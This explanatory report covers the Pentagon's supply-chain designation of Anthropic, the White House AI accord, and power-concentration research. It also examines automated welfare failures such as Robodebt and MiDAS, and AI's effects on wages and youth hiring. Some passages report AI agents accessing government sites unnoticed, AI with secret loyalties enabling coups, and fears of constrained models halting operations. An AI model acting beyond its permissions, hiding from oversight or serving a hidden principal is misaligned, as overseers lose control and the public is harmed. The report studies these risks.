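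- In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told his department to put "any lawful use" into its AI contracts.
- On February 24 he demanded that Anthropic accept such a term by February 27. The company refused a day early.
- On March 3 he determined that Claude's use in the department's systems was a significant supply-chain risk.
- On March 6 the department ordered its staff to remove Anthropic's products as soon as practical, and within 180 days at most.

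Hegseth designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two different laws, and the courts have split. In August a federal judge in San Francisco, Rita Lin, struck down one designation as "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*). Lin also blocked President Trump's government-wide ban on Anthropic and an order barring military contractors from doing any business with it. In September an appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one.

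Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports that the majority accepted Hegseth's concern that "overly constrained AI models" could shut down unexpectedly and make a military operation fail. Anthropic argued that AI is not yet reliable enough for autonomous weapons and that domestic surveillance violates fundamental rights, and it says the designation has cost it billions of dollars in business. In October it asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) quotes its argument that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors without any evidence of hostility or bad motive. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) thinks a rehearing is likely because the full court has reversed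 rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

The military's fear of dependence is reasonable, because a customer that can't change a system or be sure it will keep running has good reason to buy another one. But the Pentagon could have switched by ending the contract. The real disagreement is over the risk designation, which goes further by also excluding the supplier from the systems that contractors run for the department. This punishes the supplier's refusal as well as responding to it.

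In terms of the five questions, Anthropic could set limits on the system, and the Pentagon could replace it as the supplier. The 180-day limit shows that even the world's best-funded military needed time to switch. The Pentagon had the stronger position, largely because rival models were available. But Anthropic kept its restrictions and went on to a record share sale, so losing one very large customer didn't force it to give in.

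### The White House Accord

The US government has been much gentler with the industry as a whole. On September 29, 2026, Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX. The accord is a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*).

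The Accord had no dates until the companies met the administration's AI task force in December. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) lists what they agreed then. By December 31, 2026, each company is to form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor, and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. By January 31, 2027, each is to have minimum standards for those controls and aim to hold a meeting of an independent board committee that reviews compliance. The companies have not agreed on a deadline for the auditors to finish.

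Görgen (2026), in *The AI “owners” are in and out of control*, objects that the audits go to the companies' own boards and that no public authority receives the reports or can impose sanctions. He has a strong case on the five questions, because although the auditors will see more than outsiders do now, the Accord gives nobody outside the companies the power to change a model, block its use or withdraw it. The Accord also leaves out Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle, which together own about 35% of the world's AI computing power. A defender could reply that the government hardly needs sanctions in the text if it can blacklist a supplier within two weeks of a dispute. But compliance would then depend on how the administration in office feels about each company, which is much less predictable than a law.

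### Could a handful of people end up in control?

Some researchers worry about a far more extreme outcome, in which AI helps a small group seize power. *AI-Enabled Coups*, a 2025 report by Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar for the research group Forethought, identifies three ways this could happen. Leaders could replace staff with AI systems loyal only to them. Somebody could build secret loyalties into AI systems that others use, or a few people could get exclusive access to the most capable systems.

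*Paths to extreme power concentration* (nonplus, 2026), published in Forethought's newsletter in November 2026, puts the chance that fewer than 25 people end up controlling the future at about 23%. In this estimate, more than half of that risk involves a head of government. The two largest routes are an autocracy that overtakes the democracies in AI, and a democratic head of government who joins forces with a leading AI company. Routes that involve only a company leader add up to about 8%, mainly because a company would have to get past its own government, which can see it growing too powerful and has the means to stop it.

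The 23% estimate is conditional on superintelligence arriving this century and on researchers solving the alignment problem, so that AI systems reliably do what the people in charge of them intend. If the chance of both is 50%, the estimate implies an overall risk of about 11.5%, not counting any risk if either condition fails. The numbers are largely one person's judgement. The author combines gut estimates with a simple model whose inputs are more detailed gut estimates, and gives wide ranges. The ranking of the routes and the reason given for it are more useful than the percentages.

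That reason is open to challenge. Cotra (2026), in *Could a company overpower nations?*, argues that the leading AI company could gain unprecedented power. She expects every military to depend wholly on AI for protection against other countries' AI. A government whose soldiers, analysts and cyber defences all relied on one company's models would have trouble using them against that company. The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic fits the more reassuring view for now, since the state acted quickly and had other suppliers. Cotra also notes that the top companies are within a few months of each other and that ChatGPT and Claude are fairly interchangeable. If one company pulled far ahead, the 180 days might become several years, and the 8% would look too low.

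Either outcome would be a huge change from the present. According to 80,000 Hours' *Extreme power concentration*, no company today earns as much as 1% of world GDP, and over two billion people live in electoral democracies.

### Decisions that no person reviews

In Lorvia, the system freezes small refunds without a person deciding each case. Officials chose the threshold, and the developer trained the model. Ride-hailing drivers face a similar problem when an algorithm deactivates their accounts and they have few ways to appeal.

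Whether the AI itself has control in such cases depends on whether it is what Chin and colleagues call an entity, which sets goals, or a system, which an entity uses to achieve them. The refund checker is a system. It settles thousands of cases, but it can't decide to pursue another aim, and the agency could switch it off tomorrow. The distinction is less clear for AI agents that choose their own intermediate steps. Görgen describes how OpenAI's agents accessed websites of the US Department of Commerce and the securities regulator in mid-2026 without the company noticing at the time. OpenAI had the power to stop the agents but couldn't use it while it was unaware of what they were doing.

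In November 2026, AI leaders publicly disagreed about how far people should deliberately hand decisions over to AI. *Scoop: AI leaders clash over surrendering human free will* (Axios, 2026) reported that some Anthropic employees think humanity will give decision-making power to superintelligent AI, and in many cases should. It also cited past remarks by Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei about turning life-critical decisions over to AI. OpenAI's Sam Altman and Meta's AI chief Alexandr Wang both argued for keeping humans in charge, without naming Anthropic. Anthropic said it trains Claude not to undermine human oversight.

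Amodei called it "absurd" to suggest that he favours surrendering human free will, according to *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Newsweek, 2026). He said AI should remain subject to democratic processes, and distinguished AI that governs society from AI that completes a task, such as driving a car. Axios stood by its report. These leaders all sell AI systems that act with little supervision, and each has commercial reasons to sound more responsible than the others, so their statements are weak evidence of what their companies will do.

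Handing over a decision is easiest to justify where a system makes fewer fatal mistakes than people do, because insisting on a human decision may then cause deaths. But people who stop deciding may lose the ability to notice and correct errors. Amodei's distinction works well for a car, whose passenger chooses the destination and can get out. It is harder to apply to a tax agency, where checking a refund is a task but withholding someone's money is also an act of government. Lorvia's officials would still be governing if they read a sample of the frozen claims every month, could release any of them the same day, and had a second supplier ready. If they did none of this, the model would in practice determine who gets paid, without anyone having voted for that arrangement.

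## Checking what automated public decisions do to the people subject to them

A state usually has only one agency for each tax or benefit, so a single automated system can affect everyone the agency deals with, even if no other institution uses that system. A Lorvian taxpayer with a frozen refund can't take her claim to another tax agency, whereas a job applicant rejected by a shared algorithm can at least look for an employer that uses a different one.

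### From linked records to a smaller payment

Mira, a hypothetical claimant, receives housing benefit. Her agency compares its files with tax records, finds that they list different incomes for her, and cuts her payment. Caseworkers used to make most of the judgments in this process.

| Stage | What happens to Mira | Who used to judge | Who judges now |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linked records | Software matches her benefit file to a tax record | A caseworker chose which documents to request | Whoever picks the databases and writes the matching rule |
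| Score | Software marks the difference as suspicious | A caseworker considered innocent explanations | Officials who set the threshold, or the supplier of the model |
| Notice | A letter gives her 21 days to explain | A caseworker could phone her first | Whoever wrote the letter and set the deadline |
| Payment change | She doesn't reply, so the payment falls | A caseworker, perhaps with a supervisor | Officials who decided what silence means |
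| Appeal | She asks for a review | A reviewer, then a judge | The same people, who may see only the software's result |

*From Street-Level to System-Level Bureaucracies* (Bovens and Zouridis, 2002) examines Dutch student grants and traffic fines. In both, caseworkers had largely stopped deciding individual cases, and much of their discretion had passed to the people who designed the systems.

Those designers make their judgments once, in advance, for everybody. This gives courts a written rule to read, which they can't do with the habits of 500 caseworkers, and gives prejudiced officials fewer chances to act on their prejudice. But the designers never meet Mira, and some of their most important choices look purely technical. If the software treats silence as an admission, someone whose letter went to an old address can lose a month's rent. If a contractor writes the software, its programmers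 may also settle points that the law leaves open, such as how to count wages earned in March and paid in April.

### Australia's averaged incomes

The best-documented failures of automated benefit systems are old, and most of the technology was simple. Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from July 2015 to November 2019, used only arithmetic. The government took a person's annual income from the tax office, spread it evenly over the year, and compared the result with what the person had reported each fortnight. An expert adviser to the royal commission on the scheme explained in The Conversation that this method assumes stable earnings, which many part-time workers and students don't have.

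Suppose a student earns $1,500 a fortnight for half the year, then claims benefit for the other 13 fortnights and truthfully reports no income. Averaged over the whole year, her $19,500 comes to $750 a fortnight. If the benefit falls by 50 cents for every dollar above $150, using that average produces a debt of $300 a fortnight, or $3,900, although she received the right amount. Staff had previously treated such mismatches as leads to investigate, but under Robodebt the recipient had to disprove the debt.

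Counts of the people affected differ because they measure different things. The New Daily (2023) reported that the government wrongly recovered more than A$750 million from 381,000 people. Mortgage Business reported A$1.73 billion in unlawful debts, paid and unpaid, against more than 400,000 people. The government that set up the royal commission refers to over 500,000 victims. The commission called the scheme "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal", as quoted in the Prime Minister of Australia's *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*.

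The error was easy to find, but the government took years to correct it. According to Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform*, tribunals repeatedly rejected income averaging in individual cases, but the government kept using it for everyone else. APRA's *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024) recounts that the government faced heavy public criticism by the end of 2016 and stopped relying solely on averages three years later. In 2020 it cancelled all debts based on averaging.

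In June 2026 a judge approved a further A$475 million in compensation for about 125,000 robodebt claimants, an average of A$3,800 each. SBS News' *Robodebt victims share in millions as Australia's largest-ever class action settlement approved* (2026) puts the total cost to the government above A$2.4 billion and reports that some victims went without food or died by suicide. According to AAP News' *Compensation payouts to robodebt victims to be tax free*, the government has since planned a law to exempt the payments from tax and from income tests, which could otherwise reduce recipients' benefits.

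### Michigan's automatic fraud findings

Michigan's unemployment agency made a similar mistake with MiDAS, a $52 million system it began using in October 2013. A federal appeals court described the procedure in *Cahoo v. SAS Analytics* (2019). The software spread a worker's quarterly earnings across the weeks of the quarter, so someone who had truthfully reported a week without pay could appear to be lying. The agency then sent a questionnaire, sometimes to an online account the person no longer used. If the person didn't answer within ten days, the software recorded fraud, which carried a penalty of up to four times the benefit.

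By January 2017, Michigan had made more than 20,000 wrongful accusations of unemployment fraud, and 93% of the accusations reviewed were wrong, according to Michigan Public's *State falsely penalizes thousands for unemployment benefits fraud* (2017). Bridge Michigan reports that the state later acknowledged that no human had double-checked the computer's conclusions.

University of Michigan's Ford School (2024) points to the state's finances as a reason the agency took that risk. The agency owed the federal government $3.8 billion in 2010, after unemployment had peaked at 15.3%. An agency in that position has a stronger reason to look for overpayments than for its own mistakes.

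The agency stopped the automatic findings in 2015, but victims waited for compensation until a court gave final approval to a $20 million settlement in January 2024. The Michigan Attorney General (2022) called the settlement "fair compensation". According to a news report in the AI Incident Database, only about 8,100 of the roughly 40,000 people accused appeared to be eligible, because the settlement excluded people whose money the state had first seized before March 9, 2015. Those who qualified stood to receive an average of about $2,470 before legal fees.

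MiDAS stayed in use. Michigan Capitol Confidential describes a later audit that found the agency had not made payments related to nearly 80% of some 800,000 fraud investigations open in December 2022. Fraud rose sharply during the pandemic, so many of these holds may have been justified, but any honest claimant whose payments were held had to live without the money.

### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

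The Dutch case involved the most sophisticated technology of the three, but also the most decisions by people. From 2013 the tax authority used a self-learning model to select childcare benefit applications for manual checks. The Dutch data protection authority found in 2020 that the model had unlawfully used applicants' nationality as a risk indicator. After the manual checks, officials reclaimed a whole year's benefit from some families over small errors, such as a missing document or an unpaid contribution. Investigators also targeted entire childcare agencies without using the model, so the model can't account for all the victims.

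The scandal brought down the cabinet in January 2021. By the end of 2025 the government had recognised 43,753 parents as victims, according to the Tweede Kamer's *Lijst van vragen en antwoorden* (2026), a set of government answers to the lower house of parliament. Each receives at least €30,000, and the average after a full assessment is about €40,400. The recovery operation had cost €6.9 billion by then, of which just over €1.7 billion was compensation under the two main schemes. The government hopes to finish the operation by the end of 2027.

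None of these systems was a large language model, so their error rates are weak evidence of how often a current one would be wrong. A language model that could read the Australian student's payslips might well have detected that she stopped working in June. But she could check an average with a calculator, and she would have no comparable way to check a model's risk score. Concentration among AI suppliers didn't cause these failures either. The cases are much better evidence of how agencies behave when an automated process saves money and the people it harms have little influence.

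Some of the same problems appear with newer methods. Britain's Department for Work and Pensions uses machine learning to flag suspicious requests for benefit advances, which staff then check. The department's own analysis, released in late 2024, found statistically significant differences in outcomes by age, disability, marital status and nationality.

### One wrong record, several services

Linking databases can turn one mistake into several. Suppose a tax office holds income records for two million people, and 1% of the records, or 20,000, are wrong. If housing, childcare and student support agencies all use these records, and every affected person claims from all three, the agencies will make 60,000 wrong decisions. If people appeal a quarter of those, the other 45,000 will stand, and reviewers who complete 1,000 appeals a month will need 15 months to get through the 15,000 they receive.

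Linked databases could also make correction easier. If the tax office fixes each record and every other agency updates its copy, 20,000 corrections solve the whole problem. Otherwise, Mira may win her housing appeal and still lose her childcare payment. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) generally requires an organisation that corrects personal data to notify everyone it sent the data to, but notification alone doesn't restore the payments that other agencies have already cut.

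An error rate of 1% can also mean that software wrongly flags 1% of honest people. Suppose 40,000 of the two million were overpaid and the software finds 90% of them, or 36,000. It also flags 1% of the other 1.96 million, or 19,600. About 35% of the 55,600 notices then go to people who owe nothing, although the agency could truthfully say it clears 99% of honest claimants. An assessor should therefore ask what share of the notices are wrong.

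### Faster payments, and the errors people make

The same techniques can help people get money they are owed. In 2016 Portugal began giving its discounted electricity tariff automatically to customers whose tax and social security records showed they qualified. The number of households receiving it rose from under 200,000 to around 700,000. The new recipients had presumably qualified before but hadn't applied.

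Since March 2025, France has pre-filled income declarations for two large benefits, one for people with little or no income and one for low-paid workers. Claimants can correct a figure before it affects their payment, whereas Robodebt issued debts years later.

Automation also makes it possible to pay people regularly on a scale that would otherwise need huge numbers of staff. The Dutch benefits service expected to pay 8.3 million allowances, worth about €22 billion, in 2025, and the Ministerie van Financiën's *Brief van de staatssecretaris van Financiën* (2025) reports that over 99.9% arrive on time each month. However, these payments are advances, which can arrive on time and still be the wrong amount, so a family may have to repay some of the money when the service calculates the family's final entitlement.

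Evidence on generative AI in government is thinner. Britain's Government Digital Service reported in 2025 that 20,000 civil servants who tried Microsoft's Copilot estimated that it saved them 26 minutes a day. An evaluation by the Department for Business and Trade found no robust evidence that the time saved made staff more productive. Neither study measured whether claimants got better decisions.

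Human caseworkers also make many mistakes. According to the US Department of Agriculture, payment errors in American states' food assistance amounted to 10.9% of spending in the 2024 financial year, and most were overpayments. That figure includes mistakes by applicants as well as officials. In the Dutch recovery operation, the quick first check missed 14,805 parents who were later accepted after a full assessment, about a third of all recognised victims.

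Michigan's unemployment agency finished reviewing its fraud findings in 2017 and concluded that 85% of those made by MiDAS alone were wrong, compared with 44% of those in which staff had taken some part. The cases may have differed in other ways, but human involvement probably helped. The error rate was still unacceptably high, perhaps because staff started with cases the computer had already flagged.

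More consistent treatment is a benefit only if the rule is right. Robodebt applied a faulty calculation very consistently. When caseworkers disagree, the agency at least gets a hint that something is wrong.

### Reasons, review and appeal in the EU

Article 22 of the GDPR, which the Court of Justice applied to SCHUFA's credit scores, prohibits decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly serious effects. A national law can authorise such decisions if it includes suitable safeguards. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the court added that people are entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to their data.

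EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, opposes the European Commission's proposal to loosen Article 22. According to EDRi's *The Digital Omnibus*, an early compromise text among the member states left that change out. The states agreed on a joint position on October 21, 2026 (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026), but they still have to negotiate with the European Parliament, so Article 22 remains in force unchanged for now.

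The EU's AI Act goes further in requiring agencies to explain their decisions. Under Article 86, a person affected by a decision based on a high-risk AI system, such as one that assesses eligibility for public benefits, can ask the agency to explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The article formally applied from August 2026, but a July amendment postponed the rules that define high-risk systems to December 2, 2027. According to a working paper circulated in the Council of the EU before the change, no system counts as high-risk until those rules apply, so nobody can use the right yet. Public authorities have until August 2, 2030 to bring their existing systems into compliance with the act.

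Even then, Article 86 might not cover a scheme like Robodebt, because the AI Act's preamble excludes software that only carries out rules written entirely by people, and income averaging fits that description well. But the GDPR covers automated decisions of any kind.

### The more permissive British rules

Britain replaced its version of Article 22 on February 5, 2026. Erskine-Fox's *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world* describes the change as a move from a general prohibition to a more permissive system with safeguards. An agency can now automate most significant decisions if it informs people and lets them comment, get human intervention and contest the result. Stricter limits remain for sensitive data, such as health records.

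These safeguards apply to decisions made without "meaningful" human involvement, a term that Kennedys' *The UK DUA Act’s Reform Pillars* discusses. Approving 300 recommendations an hour surely shouldn't count as meaningful involvement, but spending five minutes on each is harder to classify. Since May 2026 the Information Commissioner has had to prepare a code of practice on AI and automated decisions, according to Digital Watch's *Data Protection Act regulations bring AI code requirement into force*. British claimants can also challenge most benefit decisions before an independent tribunal, whether or not software made them.

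### Whether people use these rights

There is no EU-wide count of how often people invoke Article 22, so the best evidence comes from the benefit cases. In Michigan, a state auditor found that people missed the deadline to appeal because the agency's notices were so inadequate. Open Minds' *Michigan’s Automated Unemployment Claims System Wrongly Accused At Least 20,000 Of Fraud* (2017) reports that tribunals upheld the fraud finding in only 8% of appealed cases. People with strong cases may be more likely to appeal, so we can't infer the overall error rate from that figure. In Australia, disability or distress prevented some recipients from answering the letters.

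Dutch parents used their rights much more. They had lawyers and public attention, and at least €30,000 was at stake. Nearly 14,000 of the almost 70,000 who received a full assessment objected to a rejection. By March 2026, only 92 parents had gained recognition as victims by objecting, though thousands of objections were still open. Even when parents won a court order for the recovery agency to decide within a set time, it missed the deadline in 14,083 of 17,937 cases (79%).

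An agency can avoid a backlog of disputes by limiting how many notices it sends. If its reviewers can handle 500 disputes a month and a quarter of recipients dispute their notices, it should send no more than 2,000 notices a month, even if its software can produce more.

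## Working out who gains and who loses income

A mistaken debt notice takes money from one household, but AI also changes incomes when it works as intended, because it replaces paid work and somebody keeps the savings. AI affects what workers earn, what buyers pay and how much profit AI suppliers make. The ownership of those suppliers determines who receives that profit.

### One task under three kinds of market

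Suppose a company pays a worker $100 to prepare a set of accounts. An AI system can do the same task with $20 worth of computing, and the worker finds another job that pays $60. The company still gets its accounts, the economy gains $60 of other work, and the computing costs $20, so society is $40 better off. The price of AI affects who gets that gain but not how large it is.

| AI supply | Price of the task | Buyers | Worker | Supplier | Home country |
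|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competing suppliers | $20 | +$80 | −$40 | $0 | +$40 |
| One supplier, based at home | just under $100 | $0 | −$40 | +$80 | +$40 |
| One supplier, based abroad | just under $100 | $0 | −$40 | +$80 | −$40 |

If there is only one supplier, it can charge almost $100, because the company's only alternative is to keep paying the worker. If that supplier is foreign, its $80 goes abroad and the country is left with only the worker's loss.

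A country that imports AI breaks even at a price of $60, which is what the displaced worker earns in her new job. At $50, buyers gain $50 and she loses $40. At $70, buyers gain only $30, which is less than her $40 loss. The more her new job pays, the more the country can pay for AI and still benefit.

If she finds no other job, society is $20 worse off, leaving aside the value of her free time, because it spends $20 on computing to replace work she would have done anyway. The company still switches because it compares the price of AI with her $100 wage, not with what she could produce elsewhere.

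Real markets fall somewhere between these cases. Chip companies are probably better placed to keep part of the $80 than most model developers, because Nvidia and TSMC have few competitors, while model developers have competitors close behind them and open-weight rivals.

### When a foreign supplier sets the price

Athey and Scott Morton (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence, Competition, and Welfare*, model a small country that imports all its AI and has two industries, neither of which trades abroad. One provides basic services, using skilled and unskilled workers. In the other, many firms sell slightly different products, and AI can replace all their unskilled workers. The foreign supplier charges each firm a fixed access fee, plus a usage fee for every unit the firm produces. Unskilled workers who lose their jobs move into services, where each additional worker adds less output than the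 one before, so their wages fall.

The country's real income with AI, divided by its real income without it, is the product of three terms:

(old unit cost ÷ new unit cost)^α × (F ÷ (F + φ))^(α/(σ − 1)) × (new money income ÷ old money income)^(1 + α/(σ − 1))

Here α is the share of spending on products AI helps make, F is a fixed fee that firms already pay at home, φ is the supplier's access fee, and σ measures how readily buyers switch between products. The cost term reflects cheaper production. The fee term reflects the variety lost when the access fee keeps some firms out of the market. The income term falls if wages drop or more money goes abroad.

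In an invented example, α is 0.5, σ is 3, AI cuts unit costs by 20%, the access fee is a quarter of F, and money income falls by 5%. The three terms are then about 1.118, 0.946 and 0.938, and their product is 0.992, so the country is slightly worse off despite its firms' lower unit costs. With no access fee and the same fall in income, it would be about 5% better off.

Athey and Scott Morton's main result is that displaced workers can suffer a "double harm". They lose when cheap AI arrives, and lose again if the supplier later raises its price. Firms in this model replace all their unskilled workers or none, so a price increase may not lead them to rehire anyone. If the price of AI in the accounting example rises from $20 to $50, the company still uses AI. The former accountant doesn't get her job back, and she pays more for whatever the company sells. Standard trade theory suggests instead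 that a higher price for a machine should help displaced workers, because firms would want them back.

The fall in wages after other firms adopt AI limits what the supplier can charge, because a firm can go back to hiring people at the lower wage. If accountants now accept $60, no company will pay more than $60 for AI, and the country in the simple example breaks even. In the full model, the country can still lose, because the fees also reduce the number of firms and products. A monopolist typically uses both fees and sets them at this limit, so if a government caps only one, the supplier may raise the other.

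Changing some assumptions can soften or reverse these results. If services need skilled and unskilled workers in nearly fixed proportions, a higher AI price can help unskilled workers, because it sends skilled workers back into services, where the unskilled can work alongside them. Displaced workers also lose less if another industry can employ them productively. And if the supplier's profits stay in the country and circulate widely, the country doesn't lose that income. Athey and Scott Morton suggest that even for a country with its own suppliers, treating AI as an import can be a fair approximation if most people there don't share in the profits.

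### When workers at home build the AI

*The Economic Benefits and Costs of AI* (Jackson and Kanik, 2026) assumes instead that a country builds its own AI, and that this takes labour. It divides workers into three groups. Substitutable workers, such as translators and routine coders, do tasks that AI can do. Complementary workers, such as machine-learning engineers, are needed to build AI but could also work elsewhere. The remaining workers, such as nurses and teachers, belong to neither group, though AI can make them more productive.

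As long as firms use both AI and workers AI can replace, those workers can't earn more than the price of the AI that does the same job. As AI becomes more productive, its price falls, and so do their wages. Workers who complement AI gain because AI companies and other employers compete for them. Everyone else's pay rises in line with total output.

The equations show roughly how large these effects are. Suppose the three groups are equally large and equally important in production, only complementary workers build AI, and everyone starts with an income of $50,000.

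| Group | Before AI | AI twice as productive as when firms began adopting it | AI four times as productive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Substitutable workers | $50,000 | $34,700 | $23,200 |
| Complementary workers | $50,000 | $69,300 | $92,800 |
| Other workers | $50,000 | $52,000 | $58,000 |
| Average | $50,000 | $52,000 | $58,000 |

The average rises by 16% while a third of the workforce loses more than half its pay. Retraining doesn't close the gap in this model. If translators become engineers, engineers' wages fall. That makes AI cheaper, which lowers the remaining translators' pay in proportion. Translators who retrain still earn much more than they would have otherwise.

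In Jackson and Kanik's model, a monopoly producer makes less AI and charges more for it. Total output and engineers' wages are lower than under competition, but translators keep more of their pay. This contradicts Athey and Scott Morton's double harm because the two models make different assumptions about how firms adopt AI. Jackson and Kanik let firms combine AI and people in any proportion, so more expensive AI means more work for people. That seems right for a translation agency, which can send more or fewer documents to its human translators. Athey and Scott Morton's assumption is more realistic where a company has closed a department and rebuilt its systems around AI. Checking whether firms rehire when AI prices rise could show which case is more common.

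The same tension appears in *Price of Intelligence* (Lehr and Restrepo, 2025), which uses US data to study how a socially minded AI company should set its prices. A company that cares about total welfare should charge close to what AI costs to run. One that mainly wants to keep the labour market stable should charge more than its profit-maximising price in the short run.

Jackson and Kanik also compare a monopolist's profit with what substitutable workers lose. In their simulation, the profit is smaller than the workers' losses until AI is nearly six times as productive as it was when adoption began, so in the early years even taking all the profit wouldn't be enough to compensate the workers.

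If substitutable workers also help to build AI, for instance by testing it, their wages stop falling once AI has replaced them everywhere else, and then grow with the economy. But if AI can take over the testing too, the gap keeps widening. The model assumes that everyone finds work. It leaves out machines and buildings, so under competition all income goes to labour. Jackson and Kanik acknowledge that in practice part of the engineers' gain would go to the owners of computing equipment, energy, land and data.

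### Power over people who sell data and labour

AI companies also buy things from ordinary people, and weak competition among buyers can reduce incomes just as weak competition among sellers can. The World Bank's *AI’s Political Impact* examines two such problems, data externalities and monopsony.

A data externality arises because one person's data reveals things about similar people. Suppose a ride-hailing company can earn $10 million a year from the travel records of a million passengers. If one passenger withholds her records, the company can predict her journeys almost as well from the records of similar passengers, so it loses perhaps two cents. It therefore has no reason to offer anyone more than two cents, or $20,000 in total, for data that earns it $10 million. Making each passenger the legal owner of her data would change little, because the company would still lose only two cents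 if she refused to sell. A large group would have more bargaining power if its members withheld their records together. Small pilots in India and Kenya are testing this approach, but there is little evidence so far on whether it works at a large scale.

The argument is stronger for companies whose business is predicting what people will do than for developers of the leading models, which depend less on user data.

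Monopsony is a market with so few buyers of labour that they can set wages below the value workers add. A company that employs 100 people at $2.00 an hour might have to offer $2.02 to attract one more. If it pays everyone the same, the new worker costs it $4.02 an hour, which is her own $2.02 plus two cents for each of the others. So the company stops hiring when another worker would add $4 an hour, twice what it pays. If the market had many employers, a rival could offer that worker $3 and still make money.

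Data labelling may be such a market. A few companies, including Scale AI and Sama, hire people around the world to mark up the images and text that AI systems learn from. A 2023 investigation found that some labellers in Kenya, whose work included reviewing graphic content, earned $1.32 to $2.00 an hour. The minimum wage at the time was about $1.20. Fairwork, a project that rates online work platforms, assessed 16 and found that none met its basic standards on pay, conditions, contracts, management and worker representation.

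Low pay alone doesn't prove monopsony, because wages can also be low in a competitive market if many people want the work and have few alternatives. To tell the difference, an assessor would need to compare what labellers earn with what AI developers pay for their output. The lack of extra pay or psychological support for disturbing work suggests monopsony more strongly, since employers who had to compete for staff would probably offer both. The companies can also move the work to another country fairly cheaply, which makes it harder for labellers to win better terms.

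Uber uses algorithms to assign trips and set fares for about nine million ride-hailing drivers. Each driver sees only her own trips, while the company sees everyone's. Constantly changing prices make drivers' incomes less predictable. A Dutch court found that Uber's system of performance categories had "a disciplining and instructing effect". In 2021, Britain's Supreme Court ruled that Uber drivers are workers with a right to the minimum wage and paid leave.

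These rulings are good evidence that Uber controls how drivers work, but they don't measure how much less drivers earn because of that control. The loss depends heavily on drivers' alternatives. Uber can more easily underpay a driver who would have to build up a new rating from nothing elsewhere than one who can switch to a rival app within a minute.

### What the employment figures show

The best evidence on whether AI is already replacing workers comes from payrolls. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) used records from ADP, an American payroll company, to follow the same firms from January 2021 to June 2026. These firms had between 3.5 and 5 million full-time employees in any month. The researchers sorted occupations into five groups by how exposed their tasks are to language models, then compared employment across groups and ages.

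Between November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 11% in the two groups of jobs most exposed to AI and rose by about 10% in the other three. Young people's employment in the exposed jobs was therefore 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the others (89/110 = 0.81). This is the gap the study is known for, and it was up from 15% in July 2025. It arose mainly because employers hired fewer young people, not because more of them left, and base pay hardly contributed. Experienced workers had no comparable gap, and total employment at the firms studied grew by about 6%.

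The 19% figure compares young workers' employment in exposed and less exposed occupations, so it doesn't mean that 19% of them lost their jobs. If each kind of occupation employed 100 young people and ten moved from exposed jobs to less exposed ones, the numbers would be 90 and 110. Employment in the exposed jobs would then be 18% lower than in the others, with nobody out of work. Such moves probably don't explain the whole gap, since total employment of 22- to 25-year-olds at these firms was about 2% lower than in 2022, while employment in every older group had grown.

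Young people who do move may earn less, like the accountant whose pay falls from $100 to $60. *Graduating into Disruption* (2026), a US Census Bureau working paper, finds that initial employment fell by five percentage points and initial earnings by 13% among new graduates with the most AI-exposed degrees. Earnings fell partly because graduates took jobs in lower-paying industries.

Brynjolfsson and his co-authors say they have not shown that AI caused the pattern they describe. Some of the gap opened before ChatGPT's release, and it shrinks when they account for the education that different occupations require. It is also larger in ADP's data, which over-represents big firms and exposed occupations, than in national surveys. But the gap remains when they leave out technology companies and computer jobs, and it kept growing long after interest rates peaked. The decline is concentrated in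 occupations where people use AI to do tasks for them, while employment is flat or rising where AI mostly assists. An ordinary slowdown in hiring would not obviously produce that difference, so AI is probably part of the cause, though nobody can yet say how large a part. According to a policy brief from SIEPR, Stanford's economic policy institute, other researchers have found similar effects on hiring in the United States and Britain.

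The much-quoted estimate of missing white-collar jobs is weaker evidence about AI. Irwin and Brown (2026), in *1m+ missing jobs*, describe a report by the Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US that extended the 2005 to 2019 employment trend to the present. On that trend, the United States would have about 33.4 million white-collar jobs, but it has 31.9 million. White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy has added 4.4 million jobs.

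The estimate of missing jobs assumes that the old trend would have continued. If something other than AI slowed growth after 2019 by about 0.7 percentage points a year, the entire gap disappears. The report mentions higher interest rates and the end of the pandemic hiring boom as possible causes, but it has no comparison group that could separate their effects from AI's. Boak (2026), in *AI is plowing through the workplace*, reports that RAISE US is a nonprofit with more than $500 million to spend on training and similar programmes, and that its partners include Amazon, Microsoft and Anthropic. RAISE US therefore has a reason to draw attention to the problem, though this doesn't make the estimate wrong.

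Hiring can change without any visible loss of jobs, as it has in France. *Generative AI*, by Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues (Banque de France, October 2026), finds that since late 2022 permanent hires of young people have fallen more in occupations exposed to generative AI. Fewer contracts are also ending, and firms that use AI heavily employ about as many people as other firms. A company that used to hire and lose 100 people a year, and now hires and loses 80, has the same number of staff but 20 fewer openings. Le Monde Informatique's *IA générative* puts the national decline at 75,000 permanent contracts a year for people aged 21 to 29.

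However, a Statistics Canada study, reported by Head Topics in November 2026, found no broad evidence that AI had substantially reduced hiring. Youth hiring also fell in jobs with little exposure to AI, so something else must have affected young Canadians, and it may well have affected young people elsewhere.

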